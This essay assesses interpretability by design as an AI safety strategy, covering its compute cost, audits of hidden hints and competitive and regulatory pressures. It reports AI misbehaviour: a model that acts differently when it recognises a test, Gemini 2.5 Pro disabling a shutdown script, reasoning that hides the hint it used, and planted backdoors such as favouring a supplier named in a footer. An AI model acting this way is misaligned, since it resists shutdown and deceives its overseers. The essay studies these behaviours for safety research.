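Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models with downloadable weights were on average about three months behind the best closed models. A readable model with a multiplier of 1.8 would be roughly as far behind, which is a real handicap but would not rule it out. With a multiplier of 4.7, it would be more than twice as far behind.

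These delays assume that a readable design can adopt every improvement made for ordinary transformers. If it gained only a factor of 2 a year from better algorithms while ordinary models gained a factor of 2.8, its multiplier would grow 1.4-fold each year. A design that started three months behind would be about five months behind after a year and six after two. The growth rates are also two years old. Faster progress would shorten each delay in months but wouldn't make the readable model more competitive.

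## What this means for interpretability by design as a safety strategy

Interpretability by design means building a model so that people can read it, instead of training an opaque one and explaining it afterwards. As a way of making advanced AI safe, it depends on three premises:

1. Developers can build readable models at a bearable cost.
2. The readable part includes what overseers need to know.
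3. Developers will use such models for their most capable systems.

If any of these fails, the strategy does little about the most dangerous systems, though readable models could still be useful elsewhere.

### The case against explaining models afterwards

The best-known argument for readable models predates large language models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an explanation of an opaque model can never match it completely, because a perfect explanation could replace the model. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users can't tell which.

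Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data whose features already mean something. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest, uses more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models let the team find faults in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy much more.

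Her evidence about accuracy doesn't carry over well to language models, because they have to construct their own features from raw text, whereas an input like a person's age already means something before training starts. Her objection to unfaithful explanations carries over better, and the dispute about attention maps is a good example.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) makes a similar case for neural networks. It discusses sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features. When researchers ran GPT-4 on vectors rewritten by an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. This compute multiplier of 10 is higher than the estimates for most of the attention designs.

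But OpenAI didn't have to accept that loss in its product, because it could run the original GPT-4 and use the autoencoder only for study. The extra loss measures how much the explanation leaves out. A readable architecture closes this gap by making the product itself worse, so the choice is partly between a less accurate explanation and a less capable model.

Sharkey and colleagues think that training only for performance and interpreting the result later may not be the best approach. They suggest fine-tuning for interpretability to avoid the cost of training from scratch. Draye and colleagues later did this with attention links. Sharkey and colleagues also report that many earlier attempts to make activations interpretable were uncompetitive and still allowed superposition.

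Surveys from 2026 disagree about how much performance models lose when they are built to be interpretable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that transparency and scale can be compatible, though one of its examples, Codebook Features, noticeably raised the model's loss. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) says that intrinsically interpretable models typically do worse on large, complex tasks. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports a "modest interpretability tax" for a model of about GPT-2's size and leaves closing the gap to future work.

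The premise that the interpretability tax is small is plausible for light restrictions on attention, such as removing attention links from a trained model or using token-only values in the last layers. It has little support for designs that restrict every layer.

### Did a hint determine the answer?

A faithful map between tokens would help an overseer answer questions about sources, such as which instruction an agent followed, which passage a summary relied on, or whether a model's stated reason played any part in its answer. Guide Labs points out that a model's written reasoning may be plausible without being tied to the computation that produced the answer.

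Suppose a prompt contains a chemistry question with four options, and a line of metadata above it reads "key: C". The model writes half a page of chemistry, never mentions the line and answers C. An auditor wants to know whether the line determined the answer.

The simplest check is to change the line and run the model many times. The results might look like this:

| Metadata | Answers C | Answers B |
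|---|---|---|
| No key | 30% | 25% |
| "key: C" | 90% | 4% |
| "key: B" | 6% | 88% |

At most 30 of the 90 C answers would have been C without the key, so at least two thirds of them depended on it. The written chemistry was therefore not the whole reason for those answers. This check works on any model, readable or not.

However, the auditor must already suspect the line to test it, and the resulting rate doesn't show what happened in one particular answer. If the key appears twice, deleting one copy may change nothing. Testing every 100-token passage in a 50,000-token prompt would take 500 sets of runs.

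An auditor could use a readable attention map to list possible causes of an answer from a single run. In a model with a frozen token stream, a head that attends from the answer to the "C" in the metadata retrieves only the embedding of "C". The auditor could subtract that contribution and see whether the probability of answering C falls.

The model could also use the key without any such link. An early head at option C could fetch the matching letter from the metadata, and a feed-forward layer could then mark that option in the context stream. A later head at the answer would attend to option C because of the mark. The answer's attention map would look just like that of a model that had solved the problem. The auditor would have to follow a second link, from option C back to the metadata, and work out that the match mattered.

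The half page of chemistry makes the key's influence harder to trace. The key may have influenced an early step, such as which bond the model decided would break, and the rest may have followed from what the model had already written. The map for the final answer would then correctly show attention to the model's own conclusion, but finding the key would mean working back through hundreds of tokens. It would be quicker to delete the line containing the key and let the model write its reasoning again.

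Deleting metadata from a prompt can mislead an auditor if the shortened prompt is unlike anything in training. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B avoids this problem because it was trained on masked text, so it has a learned representation of "no information at this position". An auditor can mask the metadata without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. This may be more useful for checking hints than a readable attention map, and it doesn't require restricting attention.

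A very sparse map could in principle support the opposite finding, that the key had no effect. If no chain of open links led from the metadata to the answer, including through the written reasoning, the key's content could hardly have reached the answer. Such cases are probably rare, because even a few links per layer create many indirect routes.

### What a map between words would miss

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gives an example of a step that even a faithful attention map could not show. Anthropic's researchers trace features inside ordinary models. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated a feature for "Texas" on the way to "Austin". An attention map could show that "Dallas" and "capital" contributed to the answer, but not "Texas", because that word isn't in the prompt.

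The hidden step is harmless here, but a model also computes goals, plans and the judgement that a prompt is a test, and these need not match any word in the text. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and Google DeepMind's interpretability team report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector that represented this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

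A readable attention map might have shown which phrases gave the tests away, and that would help people write better tests. It would not have shown that the model had classified the situation as a test, or that this classification changed its behaviour. The researchers found the vector by comparing one pair of prompts in a model not designed to be readable.

Another reason deception is hard to see in an attention map is that a model may have to read a number in a report before it can misstate it. An honest answer and a false one could then give the same words the same weights, and differ only in what later layers do with them. Rudin makes a similar point with a photo whose attention maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same.

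The premise that the readable part of the model includes what overseers need therefore holds for some risks, such as instructions hidden in a document or answers that rely on forbidden information. It mostly fails for deception and power-seeking, the risks that worry Amodei most. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the dangers of interpretability research, and an exact map of word influence could easily encourage such confidence.

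Other designs make a part of the model readable that is more directly relevant to safety. *Safe Transformer* (Iwasawa, 2026) adds a bottleneck to an already trained model, with one bit that determines whether the model helps or refuses. People can read the bit and override it, and attacks in standard tests succeeded at most 0.7% of the time. The method needs only light fine-tuning. But the bit reveals very little. It doesn't show why the model classified a request as safe, and the rest of the content is carried by further bits without assigned meanings.

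### Ambitious and pragmatic research

Amodei wants interpretability to become something like a medical scan that finds lying, power-seeking and other faults in a model. In 2025 he expected this to work within five to ten years but worried that very powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. His plan relied on better analysis of ordinary models, so it supports the goal of readable AI without depending on architectures built to be readable.

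Nanda's team is less hopeful about fully understanding networks. They were disappointed by progress in reverse-engineering them and found that most methods work poorly on large models, agents and long chains of reasoning. They now choose a concrete safety problem and try the simplest method first. They see some progress on inherently interpretable models but "no signs" that these will become cheap enough to use for frontier models.

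A Google DeepMind study of shutdown shows the appeal of this approach. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind weight-sparse transformers, replies in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the field has found increasingly simple and faithful circuits. Gao also argues that understanding a mechanism helps when competing hypotheses are otherwise hard to tell apart. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* is more cautious, calling the work "a very ambitious bet" and a complement to analysing ordinary models.

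The pragmatic objection is the stronger one against the attention designs at present. A readable model has to beat simple methods such as changing the prompt, and no one has compared any of the six main designs with such methods on a safety problem. Readability also doesn't automatically bring other benefits. Nanda's team expected interpretable classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

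But reading a model's written reasoning works only if the reasoning is honest, and in the chemistry example it left out the key. If advanced models learn to behave well whenever they detect a test, changing the prompt will also become less informative. Gao's argument is strongest in such cases, although these cases also require access to the model's conclusions, which a readable attention map doesn't provide.

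No frontier developer appears to have announced plans to use a readable architecture for its main models. Guide Labs argued in August 2026 for building interpretability into training, but it sells interpretable models and has not trained one at the frontier.

### Why a small handicap can block adoption

If a company with a three-month lead over its competitor adopts a design that sets it back three months, it loses that lead. If both companies adopted the design, the gap would stay the same, but neither benefits from going first. Customers can also notice that a model is less capable much more easily than that its attention map is more faithful.

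A few weeks can be valuable to a leading AI company. In late 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

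It is possible to compare such delays with the interpretability tax. If effective computation grows by a factor of *g* a year, accepting a delay of *t* years would cover a compute multiplier of gᵗ. The table uses the earlier estimates of 12 for *g* if spending and algorithms both keep improving, and 2.8 if only algorithms do:

| Delay | Where it comes from | Multiplier, both trends | Multiplier, algorithms only |
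|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's wait before a new frontier model helps improve later ones | 1.1 | 1.04 |
| 6 weeks | Anthropic's postponed training run | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 60 to 90 days | The wait that Amodei recommended | 1.5 to 1.8 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| 1 to 2 years | The extra time that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce risk | 12 to 144 | 2.8 to 8 |

The first two delays are too short for any of the designs with an estimated multiplier. Ninety days would be just about long enough for sparse post-training, with its estimated multiplier of 1.8, if both trends continued.

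Even this comparison understates the disadvantage of readable architectures. Anthropic's 14-day wait limits only one use of a finished model, which the company can still sell, whereas a readable architecture makes every product less capable for as long as the company uses that architecture.

Companies and governments seem willing to consider delays of weeks or a few months. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), notes that Anthropic's 14-day wait is well below Amodei's own recommendation and attributes the gap to competition and investors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly short. Over the six further model generations that Häggström assumes, the waits would total only 84 days.

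Longer delays would need coordination. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without companies losing their commercial position. In *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, White (2026) reports that other major developers backed the call but that policymakers' reactions were mixed. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still describes a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

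If companies did gain a year, they might not use it to build readable architectures. They could instead improve their tests and security or analyze existing models, none of which requires retraining a model from scratch.

### Rules and buyers

Regulation could remove the penalty for being the first developer to adopt a readable architecture. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when an equally good interpretable one exists. This rule would not affect frontier language models, because no readable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Nobody could prove that for a language model, so the rule would effectively ban opaque language models in the areas it covered.

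Rudin's weaker proposal seems more useful here. It would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how well interpretable ones perform. AI developers could train the best readable designs at small scale and publish their compute multipliers, along with tests of how faithful the maps are. This would cost little compared with a frontier training run. Regulators would learn whether the tax was falling without requiring a particular architecture.

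Amodei opposed mandatory interpretability tests in 2025 because the methods were too immature for a law to specify. He preferred requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability. His November 2026 outline for legislation has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and pacing. None is about architecture. But embedded evaluators, who would work inside companies with access like an employee's, are most likely to benefit from a readable model. If they found it saved them time or revealed more problems, they could give developers a practical reason to accept the interpretability tax.

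Buyers might also create demand for interpretability. Amodei notes that the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that market, and says Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability in such industries. However, Rudin points out that European data protection rules in 2018 did not clearly require explanations to be accurate or faithful. If a plausible explanation satisfies the law, a lender has no reason to pay for a faithful one. Many lending decisions also depend on figures such as income and debt, and for these a short scoring formula may work as well as a language model.

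Trade secrets are less of an obstacle here than in Rudin's examples. A three-rule model is hard to sell once everyone knows the rules, but a company can keep a readable transformer's parameters private and let auditors examine them. Only the company and the people it gives access to could then read the model.

### Uses below the frontier

A small, specialised system doesn't have to match the best general model. One candidate is a classifier that searches medical notes for signs of diabetes, where Jain and Wallace found that a few telltale words determine the answer. Another is a filter that looks for hidden instructions in documents before an agent reads them. Users of either system would want to know which words triggered the result, and they could test the explanation by deleting those words. For systems this small, using 1.4 times the compute is a minor increase.

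Readable models could also help researchers learn what to look for in ordinary ones. Nanda's team is wary of this use and doesn't consider toy models or very small language models reliably useful starting points, because researchers may end up studying quirks that don't occur in frontier models. Draye and colleagues' results give some support to this concern, since the sparse GPT-2 relied on partly different heads from the original.

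The worry matters less when the aim is to test a tool. The correct explanation of a Transformer Program is known because the model is also code. Researchers could apply a method for finding influential words or heads and compare its output with the program. In the induction example, a good method should find that the second head depends on the first head's output. Failure would be a good reason to distrust the method, though success on such a simple model would not show that it works on a large one.

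The most informative safety test would be an audit of a model with a planted flaw. Amodei describes an exercise where one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several others found it, some using interpretability tools. The DeepMind team also regards finding a hidden goal as a good test of understanding. Researchers could plant the same flaw in a readable model and an ordinary one, then give auditors equal time with each.

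Researchers should test at least two kinds of fault, such as recommending a particular supplier whenever its name appears in a document's footer, and a general tendency to exploit loopholes in tasks. Readable attention should help auditors find the supplier's name, but it would probably do little to expose the general tendency. The sparse version of OLMo-7B is the obvious candidate for a first attempt, because it is large enough for realistic tasks and can be compared with the original model.
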